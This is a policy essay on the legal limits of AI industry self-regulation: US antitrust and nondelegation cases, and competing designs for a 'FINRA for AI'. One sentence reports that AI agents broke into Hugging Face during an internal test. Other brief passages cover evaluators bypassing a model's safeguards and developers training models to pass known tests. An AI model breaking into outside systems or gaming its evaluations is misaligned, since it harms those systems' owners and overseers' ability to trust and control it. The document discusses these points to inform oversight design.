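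## Legal limits on rule-making by private bodies

AI companies can break their joint promises with little consequence because no association can punish them. Giving an association that power is the obvious remedy, but US law restricts this in two ways. When an association lacks government backing, its binding rules are agreements between competitors, which antitrust (competition) law may prohibit. An association with government backing holds public power, which the Constitution allows only if a public agency controls how the association uses it.

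### When a common rule restrains trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains someone, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason". The challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or shutting out a rival. The companies must then show a benefit to competition, such as products that work together. If they succeed, the challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

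Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", which means that they hear no justification for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that agreements to limit output are also illegal per se.

Safety is a weak defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as contrary to the Sherman Act, in which Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

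### Telephone lines, boilers and plastic pipe

Harold Silver's securities firms in Dallas did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but relied on private telephone lines to its members. In 1959 the Exchange ordered the members to cut the lines and refused to say why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this would be an illegal boycott in an ordinary industry. The Exchange's legal duty to police its members could excuse some restraints, but not this one, because it had given Silver no notice, reasons or hearing. The Court narrowed the ruling in 1985. A private group that expels a member without a hearing does not automatically break the law, but its legal risk is much greater if it has market power or controls something its rivals need.

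*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and it had just won a customer from the dominant manufacturer. An executive of that manufacturer was vice chairman of the society's committee for that part of the code. He and his colleagues worked with the committee's chairman to write a question to the society, and the chairman then drafted the society's answer, which cast doubt on devices like Hydrolevel's. The manufacturer's salespeople used the answer against Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law because the committee's volunteers had appeared to speak for it, even though the society had gained nothing and its leadership had not approved the scheme.

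In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a company wanted the national electrical code to permit plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Steel manufacturers recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The manufacturers had broken none of the association's rules. They argued that because many governments adopt the code, they had merely been lobbying, which is legal even for selfish reasons. The Court rejected this argument, saying that a private association with financially interested members is not a legislature. It said such associations can avoid antitrust liability by deciding on the merits, under procedures that stop members with a financial stake from biasing the result.

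### Four things AI developers might agree to do

Sharing information about threats carries the least antitrust risk. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to break antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement takes a similar approach by limiting what recipients may do with a warning. The risk would come from sharing extra details, such as when a rival plans to release its next model or what it will charge.

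Agreeing on test methods is usually lawful too, but the procedure matters more. Under a 2004 law, courts must apply the rule of reason to standards organizations. An organization that notifies the government of its work owes a successful plaintiff only its actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, the organization needs openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The Forum, with six members and no outside directors, would have difficulty meeting these requirements. Even if an organization qualifies, the law does not protect the participating companies.

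The Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks could produce a dispute like Hydrolevel's. Suppose an employee of one member sits on a panel that rates a jailbreak of a rival's model as critical, and her company's sales staff then send the rating to the rival's largest customer. If she biased the rating, the Forum could be liable even if nobody else there knew. It could reduce the risk by keeping competitors' employees off the panel and letting the rated company appeal.

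Refusing to deal with firms that break the rules is much riskier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Forum and also rent out much of the computing power that AI developers use. Each is free to decide alone to serve only customers with a safety framework. If they agreed to do so, a developer they turned away could argue that its competitors controlled computing power it needed and had used that control to shut it out. Giving the developer a fair hearing would strengthen their defense, but the defense would probably still fail. Publishing a list of firms that failed an agreed test would be safer, as long as each customer remained free to ignore it.

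An agreement to slow development is the riskiest of the four. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. The commitments, inspections and penalties that make such a pause credible are also the best evidence that an agreement exists. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but no assurance that rivals will stop. If the companies sign a contract with each other, a court may treat it as a per se illegal limit on output. If each company instead signs separately with a common auditor who can trigger a pause, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work.

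A court might be more lenient than these precedents suggest, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it, whereas the engineers' customers could at least choose a more expensive engineer. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

The Supreme Court held in 1940, in a case about oil companies, that informal approval by officials gives no immunity from the Sherman Act. The six companies that signed the accord with President Trump in September are therefore still competitors making an agreement, and any limit on releases that they add to it would need a firmer legal basis than White House support.

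### What officials have offered, and how Europe differs

On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on new guidance for collaborations among competitors, which would replace guidelines they had withdrawn at the end of the previous administration, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), published ten days later, argued that policymakers already had the tools to reassure AI developers. Several commenters asked the agencies to protect joint safety work. The Mercatus Center, a think tank, wanted them to presume that AI research ventures help competition if the partners limit themselves to activities such as research and testing, which would exclude a pause in AI development.

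New guidance would show companies what the two agencies are likely to prosecute, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including senior executives, pressed for something stronger, asking the US government to help build the means to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In June, he saw no sign that Congress would pass one soon.

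Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a narrower route, giving companies a defense against antitrust claims when they make a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agreement to pause AI development would stretch the Act's purpose of securing the nation's defense and critical infrastructure, and companies could still decline to join.

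EU law gives companies more scope to justify an agreement that restricts competition. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits such agreements but exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. In principle, even a limit on output can qualify. The companies have to prove all four conditions, though, and the last would probably be the hardest to prove for a pause by every leading developer. Common standards carry less legal risk. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, an agreement on a standard normally raises no problem if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access to the standard is fair, but an association loses that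 assurance if it makes the standard compulsory.

Companies can also break EU law by agreeing not to exceed legal requirements. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Their engineers were otherwise free to cooperate on technical matters. A common safety rule for AI therefore needs to set a minimum that any developer may exceed.

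### Why a public agency needs the last word

If Congress orders firms to obey a private body, it largely removes the antitrust problem but creates a constitutional one. The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress and the power to execute them to the president, both of whom answer to voters, while a trade group answers to its members. The group may also use its power against its members' competitors, which can violate the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

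Both concerns arose in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). The law in that case let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours that also bound smaller producers. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Congress then rewrote the law so that boards of producers could propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court accepted this version because the boards worked under the commission's authority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the current test to these two cases. Under that test, a private body may help to govern only if it is subordinate to an agency that supervises it.

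The agency does not need to disagree with the private body often. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the role of a private company that calculates how much telephone carriers owe to a fund for affordable service. The Federal Communications Commission appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. Opponents complained that the Commission simply approved whatever it received. The Court answered that the figures could not take effect without the agency's consent, "regardless of how freely given". Even a badly understaffed agency could meet this standard, which helps anyone who wants a private body to write AI tests. But the standard gives the public little protection if the agency can't understand the tests it approves.

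### Horses, searches and fines

Courts have been stricter about enforcement, and the main cases concern horseracing. In 2020 Congress gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. At first the FTC could only check whether a proposed rule was consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC said it could not question the Authority's choice. The Fifth Circuit federal appeals court struck down this arrangement in 2022. Congress then let the FTC cancel, add to or change any of the Authority's rules, using wording borrowed from the law on FINRA and similar bodies. After that change, the court accepted the Authority's power to write rules.

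In June 2026 the same court again held the Authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional. Judge Duncan (2026) reasoned in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the Authority could investigate, demand records, search property, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC could review a penalty only afterwards, and the penalty normally applied in the meantime. The opinion describes a veterinarian who had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer, and the Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. By June the Authority had published 3,307 enforcement rulings.

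The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. It reasoned that later review was enough to defeat a challenge to the whole law, and that the FTC could write rules requiring the Authority to get permission before enforcement. Duncan replied that an agency cannot rewrite the powers Congress assigned. By September, according to the Congressional Research Service, parties from both cases had asked the Supreme Court to hear them, and the federal government wanted it to reverse the Fifth Circuit. Until the Court rules, a cautious legislator would draft laws that satisfy the Fifth Circuit's stricter view.

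FINRA's legal position is stronger than the horseracing body's. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, enforce FINRA's rules, remove FINRA's directors for cause and take away its role. Duncan relied on these differences but declined to say whether FINRA was constitutional.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) already limits how FINRA can expel a broker. FINRA accused Alpine, a broker, of defying an earlier order and tried to expel it through a fast procedure that would have taken effect before the SEC considered the merits. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that expelling Alpine before SEC review probably violated the rule against private delegation. An expelled broker has to close its business, and winning before the SEC later cannot undo that, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The court let FINRA continue the proceeding but barred it from expelling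 Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for seeking review had passed.

*Alpine* was a preliminary ruling on an early record, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. Alpine's wider claims are back before the trial court, according to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*. The law firm also considers the Sixth Circuit's March 2026 decision in *Smith v. SEC and FINRA* a procedural win for FINRA but a warning on the substance. InvestmentNews' *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution* reports that other brokers have also sued, raising five constitutional claims.

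### Private or public?

Alpine also argued that FINRA has too little supervision if it is private, and that its directors were not properly appointed if it is really part of the government. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints the most senior federal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking officers.

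A corporation that is called private can still legally be part of the government. Under a 1995 ruling about the railroad company Amtrak, this is the case if the government created the corporation by special law, for public purposes, and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit found that the horseracing Authority met none of these conditions, partly because its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress acted. A racetrack has asked the Supreme Court to overturn that finding. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry, 2026), a December 3 piece from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the racetrack's position and argues that such directors need the same kind of appointment as federal officers.

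Having the government appoint a body's board therefore makes the body look more subordinate to the government, which helped in *Consumers' Research*, but also more like part of it. Congress can satisfy both doctrines by having the head of a department appoint the directors and keep the power to dismiss them. The SEC uses this method to appoint the board that oversees company auditors. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated that board as part of the government and accepted the method of appointment, but struck down its members' strong protection against dismissal.

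The supervising agency may be less independent than it used to be. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against laws that protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal (discussed in Somin, 2026, *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*). If an agency has the final say over which AI models a company may release, a president could probably replace the officials who decide against a favored company.

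### Frazier's case against copying FINRA

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier applies these doctrines to proposals for a "FINRA for AI" in his paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. He accepts the practical case for such a body. The abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), argues that government lacks the developers' expertise, moves too slowly and is poorly placed to advance the science of testing, and that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than a US agency.

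In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) argues against using FINRA as a model for AI, starting with the history of securities regulation. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman wanted the exchanges to govern themselves while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the private bodies' rules and penalties. Frazier expects the same to happen to an AI body that could keep a model worth billions off the market by refusing to approve it. He argues that the Constitution requires more supervision of a private body as its power to coerce grows, and that this supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

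The history supports only part of this. Congress tightened control in 1975 without a court order, because self-regulation had performed badly. The constitutional requirements for rule-writing are also fairly light after *Consumers' Research*. An agency could approve a new test for biological risks within days if the statute allowed it to skip the usual rounds of public comment. Frazier's dilemma is much more serious for enforcement, where the Fifth Circuit requires agency involvement before the private body acts.

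Frazier would split the work in two ways, the first of which is by function. Private bodies would do research, write standards, test models and audit companies, while an agency would have to make or promptly review any decision that compelled disclosure, punished a company or blocked a release. This division follows the cases closely, but the place of certification is less clear. He suggests that a hybrid body might issue provisional certificates, but if the law makes a certificate a condition of release, refusing one blocks the model as an order would. Refusals would then need agency review too, with a deadline and a rule for what happens if the agency misses it.

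The second division is by risk. A private body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum that no private body could go below. Each supervisor would know its subject, and developers of single-purpose models could skip irrelevant tests.

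Frazier says that separation makes the constitutional analysis more manageable, but only the division by function helps much. If four small bodies could each ban a model without review, each would raise the same constitutional problem. The division by risk also suits general-purpose models poorly, because they would have to satisfy every body. If each of four bodies wrongly held up 5% of safe models, and their mistakes were independent, about 19% of safe models would be wrongly delayed (1 − 0.95⁴). No existing agency is an obvious choice to handle the risk of losing control of an AI system. And where evaluators compete for developers' business, a lenient one may attract more of it. Frazier recognizes this danger and relies on the federal minimum to contain it, so the scheme depends heavily on the government center that sets that minimum.

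He advises that Congress charter the bodies and that politically accountable officials appoint the leaders of those with coercive powers. This raises another difficulty, because a body with both features might well be part of the government under the Amtrak test. That would not make it unlawful, but its supporters could no longer defend it as a private organization.

### The features of a lawful body

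The table sets out a design that courts should uphold even under the stricter rulings. It assumes that Congress has passed a statute making the rules compulsory, because competitors that bind one another without such a statute still risk liability under the Sherman Act.

| Feature | Lawful arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules and tests | The private body proposes, and an agency can change or reject any rule before it takes effect | *Sunshine Anthracite*, *Consumers' Research* |
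| Routine testing | Private assessors follow criteria the agency has approved | They advise and cannot punish |
| Demands for records, searches and charges | The agency acts, or approves the step beforehand | Fifth Circuit, 2026 |
| Fines, suspensions and blocked releases | They take effect only after the agency has reviewed the merits | *Alpine*, Fifth Circuit |
| Directors | The head of a department appoints and can dismiss them | Appointments Clause |
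| Decisions about one company | No competitor's employee votes, and the company gets notice, reasons and a hearing | *Silver*, *Hydrolevel*, due process |
| Limits on the pace of development | The statute sets the trigger and requires the pause | Sherman Act |

Prior approval can be quick if the agency has staff on duty and a deadline measured in days. In an emergency, however, a dangerous model could cause harm before the agency finishes its review. The statute should therefore let the agency itself suspend a model immediately and hold a prompt hearing afterwards.

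The agency also needs full power to enforce the rules on its own. In horseracing, Congress gave most of that power to the private Authority alone. If the Fifth Circuit's ruling stands, the horseracing rules will remain valid, but the FTC will have few means to enforce them. The SEC could take over from FINRA if a court struck down FINRA's powers, though it would need many more staff.

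## Proposals for a self-regulator of frontier AI

A self-regulator would need a statute to have real power over AI developers, and Congress has not passed one. But in 2026 the idea of a "FINRA for AI" spread from a legal website to the heads of the leading developers and then to the White House, where it seems to have stalled.

### From a voluntary review to a stalled order

According to an April article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, every major frontier developer except xAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum had no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

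On June 2 President Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Within weeks, officials nonetheless imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at their request. Both companies called these moves excessive, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported.

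After that, a regulator with fixed procedures looked more attractive to developers. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a US standards body modeled on FINRA. He hoped to launch it by the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei roughly agreed on outside testing before release and on a US-led body that could limit access to dangerous models.

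Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for the most advanced developers, but by late August the order had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

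The administration chose the voluntary accord of September 29 instead. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the launch to praise the policy of working with AI companies rather than regulating them. A government task force now oversees the accord. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and supervised FINRA as head of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It has since agreed deadlines with the six signatories, but Stan notes that their pledges remain voluntary. In early December there was no public sign that the draft order had progressed or that Hassabis's body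 would open by the end of the year.

### Three designs

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that the new body set benchmarks and class any model that scores high enough as a frontier model. Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception, and the body would update them perhaps every quarter. It would eventually write tests that developers had never seen, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

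In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Mark Thomas, who has worked at the White House budget office, describes in detail a self-regulator with elections, appeals and a dedicated public supervisor. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, instead proposes dividing the work among three sets of institutions. One would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, another would build shared testing tools, and a third would evaluate the models.

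| Question | Hassabis | Thomas | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | Nobody at first; later, frontier models must pass to enter the US market | US developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations | Not settled; developers would make multiyear commitments |
| Who pays? | Mostly industry | Providers of computing power, through a levy | Neutral funders for specifications, industry for shared tools |
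| Who sits on the board? | Members include independent experts and open-source representatives | Independent governors, with two or three more seats than industry | Members include allied governments and public interest groups |
| Is access to models guaranteed? | Only once review is compulsory | Yes, including models for internal use | Yes, by agreement, including unreleased models |
| Can it delay a release? | Yes, once review is compulsory | Yes | Not specified |
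| Who supervises it? | The federal government, with no agency named | A new agency in the Commerce Department | Possibly the SEC |
| Where can a developer appeal? | Not specified | To the board, the supervisor, then a federal court | Not specified |
| Who sees secret findings? | Not specified | Staff with security clearances | Different readers at three levels |

Most of the details in this table are missing for the Treasury-backed plan. When Bloomberg reported on it in July, it was unclear what the body would test, who would pay, and what the SEC would do. Other federal agencies oversee the self-regulators for electricity reliability and horseracing. Fortune (2026) overlooked these bodies when it wrote that the SEC is the only agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. Thomas credits the SEC's experience but thinks it lacks the technical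 staff and security clearances to judge a test for biological or cyber threats. He would build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models.

#### The board

Even with the independent majority Thomas proposes, a united industry side could win with little independent support. If a board had 10 industry governors and 12 independent ones, industry would need only two independent votes. Industry governors could well unite on some questions, especially since some developers own shares in others. Nguyen and colleagues also warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually change a board's priorities.

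A candidate for independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, so the developers' representatives could reject anyone likely to be hard on them. At FINRA, by contrast, the whole board appoints the public governors. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects. The supervisor could veto candidates but could not appoint one the industry had rejected.

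He would also let only the board remove its members, to protect them from a president who can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies. This could make the body harder to defend in court, since judges have defended FINRA partly because the SEC can remove its directors.

#### Money and access

Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each. A body with 200 of them would spend $200 million on their pay alone, about twice INPO's whole budget in 2010. If companies spent $300 billion a year on AI computing in the United States, a levy of 0.1% would raise $300 million. Cloud providers would pass the levy on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withdraw its money. Thomas proposes that the statute set a minimum and maximum rate.

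Nguyen and colleagues are stricter and would bar AI companies from funding any of the work of defining safety. They do not say where the neutral money would come from. If Congress provided it, the work would depend on the yearly appropriations that Thomas wants to avoid. They would let companies fund other parts of the system under multiyear agreements that cover both funding and access, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either one after a bad result.

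Access before release is also too narrow. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a review that begins 30 days before release could easily come too late for such an incident. Both Thomas and the Council on Foreign Relations article would cover internal systems, which I think is essential now that developers run large teams of agents on their own computers.

#### Secret findings

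Unlike a FINRA examiner, who may find a fraud, a frontier AI examiner may find a working method of attack. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They propose three levels of disclosure: a public rating, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for officials with security clearances. A small group in the intelligence agencies would advise on threats but not write the tests.

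This arrangement would make appeals harder. A developer can contest a failed test only if it knows what the testers did, and some of its engineers may be foreign nationals who cannot see the classified part. The appeals Thomas proposes would therefore need lawyers with security clearances and a way for judges to examine secret evidence, but he describes neither.

### An insurer that the developers own

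In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual insurer funded by the developers, much like the one that US nuclear utilities own. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool research. They argue that ordinary lawsuits are too slow and usually end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without expert investigation of the cause. All three work in AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

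Suppose six developers share all losses equally, and one of them could take a precaution that costs $300 million and cuts expected losses by $1 billion. Its share of the saving is only about $167 million, so it has no financial reason to act. The other five would save $833 million in total, so they have good reason to make the precaution a condition of insurance. A trade association can ask for the same precaution, but its members do not lose money when one of them refuses.

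The insurer would care only about losses it might have to pay. If it had $20 billion and a disaster caused $100 billion of damage, it would not pay for most of the harm. It would also have little reason to prevent harm that no victim could trace to a member. The richest developers could cover their own losses instead of joining, unless the law required them to buy insurance.

### Public alternatives

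Legislators have also drafted bills that rely more on public authority. They include Senator Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board, the revised FRONTIER Act, and the draft Great American AI Act, which has provisions on independent verification.

Anthropic has presented its own draft bill to lawmakers, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*. Under the version that leaked in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Outside evaluators would not need a license. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

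Anthropic similarly suggested to California Governor Gavin Newsom that officials should be able to seek court orders blocking the release of risky models, according to Rozen (2026) in *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI Models*. SB 53 does not give them that power. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how California carries out the law to matter well beyond the state.

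### One release under different rules

Suppose a developer submits a model on March 1 and plans to release it on March 31. On March 12 the testers get around its safeguards and make it break into a simulated hospital network. The developer adds a filter, and the next 100 attempts all fail.

If the true success rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. To rule out a rate of 0.3% with the same confidence, the testers would need about 1,000 failed attempts in a row. They ask for three more weeks, but the developer says the model is ready.

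| System | Who decides on March 31? | What happens while the evidence is unclear? |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | The developer | It can release the model |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | The body | The model stays off the US market until it passes |
| Thomas's self-regulator | The body, subject to appeal | The model stays off the market during the dispute |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, if the government sues | The developer can release the model unless the court stops it |

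The systems produce different results in unclear cases like this one. An obviously harmless model would reach the public under all of them, and an obviously catastrophic one would probably meet resistance. When review is compulsory, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough to pass, whereas in court the government has to show that it is dangerous. A weakness that testers have not managed to exploit in 100 attempts would hardly prove an imminent catastrophe.

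Whether the body is public or private matters less here than its power over releases. Warner's board would have the same effect as Hassabis's compulsory review if developers needed its approval for release, and the same effect as Anthropic's bill if the board had to ask a court to intervene. However, a public agency would be subject to freedom of information law, which does not apply to FINRA.

The cost of caution depends on how many unclear cases are false alarms. Suppose there are 20 unclear cases a year, and two of those models are dangerous. Three extra weeks of testing would delay the 18 safe models by a total of 54 weeks. If each week of delay costs $100 million, the total cost is $5.4 billion. The testing is worth that cost if it catches both dangerous models and the expected harm from each is more than $2.7 billion. A serious attack on hospitals or power grids could cause that much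 harm, but a minor security flaw would not.

Hassabis does not say in his essay what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the testers finished. A compulsory scheme needs a rule for this case. If models were approved by default, a developer could benefit from answering questions slowly, but if they were refused by default, an understaffed body could keep a safe model off the market for months.

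### The objections and the replies

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official responsible for financial institutions, makes the broadest case against relying on a self-regulator. He accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations, but not as a replacement for public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, 2026). He wants to avoid a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, likewise stresses that AI companies' decisions must serve the public interest.

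Hassabis's scheme would exempt a startup while its models were weak, but once it caught up with the leading companies, it would face tests they had helped to develop. Those companies would have an incentive to favor requirements they already met. Thomas sees this danger in the definition of membership and would have the public supervisor, not the self-regulator, set the membership threshold. That helps with the threshold, but companies could still tilt the tests in their own favor.

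On October 6, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked Bessent and other officials whether lobbying by technology companies had influenced the administration's AI policy, according to *如何监管AI？* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese financial newspaper Yicai.

#### Who pays the examiner

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded AI testing with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage securities they sold. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, which gave the agencies a reason to give high ratings.

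The comparison fits the September accord better than it fits a single self-regulator. Under the accord each company chooses its own auditor, so it can avoid a strict one. If the law created one examiner, developers could not choose another. They could still press it to be lenient through its board and budget, and Thomas's levy would reduce only the pressure through the budget.

#### Capture

Supporters reply that every form of regulation risks capture. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a self-regulator would replace this with a formal public process. I expect the formal process would mostly supplement the lobbying. FINRA's members, for example, vote for some of its governors and still lobby the SEC and Congress through their trade associations.

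Thomas's better reply is to let the supervisor act when the self-regulator does not. The supervisor could order the self-regulator to propose a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the proposal was inadequate. It could also punish developers directly and penalize the self-regulator for failing to enforce its rules. Thomas adds that developers will want their rivals inspected. That may be true of a rule that hurts one company more than the others, but Nasdaq's dealers, who were also rivals, protected a practice that made money for all of them.

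These powers work only if the supervisor can recognize a weak rule, so it needs many experts of its own. Its need for the self-regulator shrinks as it hires more of them.

#### Speed, expertise and pay

Hiring is the supporters' strongest argument. Federal salary limits make it very hard for an agency to compete with AI companies for staff, whereas an industry-funded private body could pay market wages. Thomas concedes that Congress could give a public agency the same freedom, along with industry funding and faster procedures, but doubts that it would. He overstates the contrast a little, because federal bank regulators such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency are already funded by fees from banks and set pay outside the usual civil service scale. But they do not pay engineers $1 million, and Congress would probably object if they did.

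Thomas proposes licensing the safety officers who sign off on evaluations inside each company, so that they could lose their license for approving a test they knew was inadequate. They would also sit on a joint committee with direct access to the board. The proposal borrows a practice that works at FINRA, which bars individuals far more often than it expels firms. It might also protect a safety officer whose managers wanted to ignore a warning.

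The argument from speed is less convincing. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) contends that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. But FINRA's own rulemaking is also slow, to judge by its proposal on brokers' outside jobs, which was still not ready to file after most of a year. Hassabis wants new tests every quarter, but under Thomas's design the supervisor would have to approve every new rule. A self-regulator could keep to that schedule only if the law let it change technical tests quickly within limits the supervisor had already approved.

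#### Objections from the other side

Some critics fear that a self-regulator would be too much like a government. The Washington Examiner published an article calling such bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state" a year before it defended the idea for AI. An August essay from the Cato Institute (2026) points out that the SEC increased its control over self-regulators partly through informal pressure. If the same happened with AI, developers would be paying for a private organization that mostly did what an agency wanted.

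This might be an acceptable outcome for the public, since a supervisor that steps in after a failure is doing its job. The objection is stronger when the pressure is political. A president could informally call the supervisor to delay a model from a company he disliked, and outsiders might never learn of it. Thomas's requirement that the supervisor give reasons for changing rules would help in rulemaking, but it would not help with this kind of informal pressure.

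#### Tests that cannot yet support a certificate

The most awkward problem, which a public regulator would face just as much, is that there is no settled science of frontier assessment, according to Nguyen and colleagues. They say that a certificate for a model may mean little after the developer changes the model. They would instead certify the developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and describe early evaluations as provisional.

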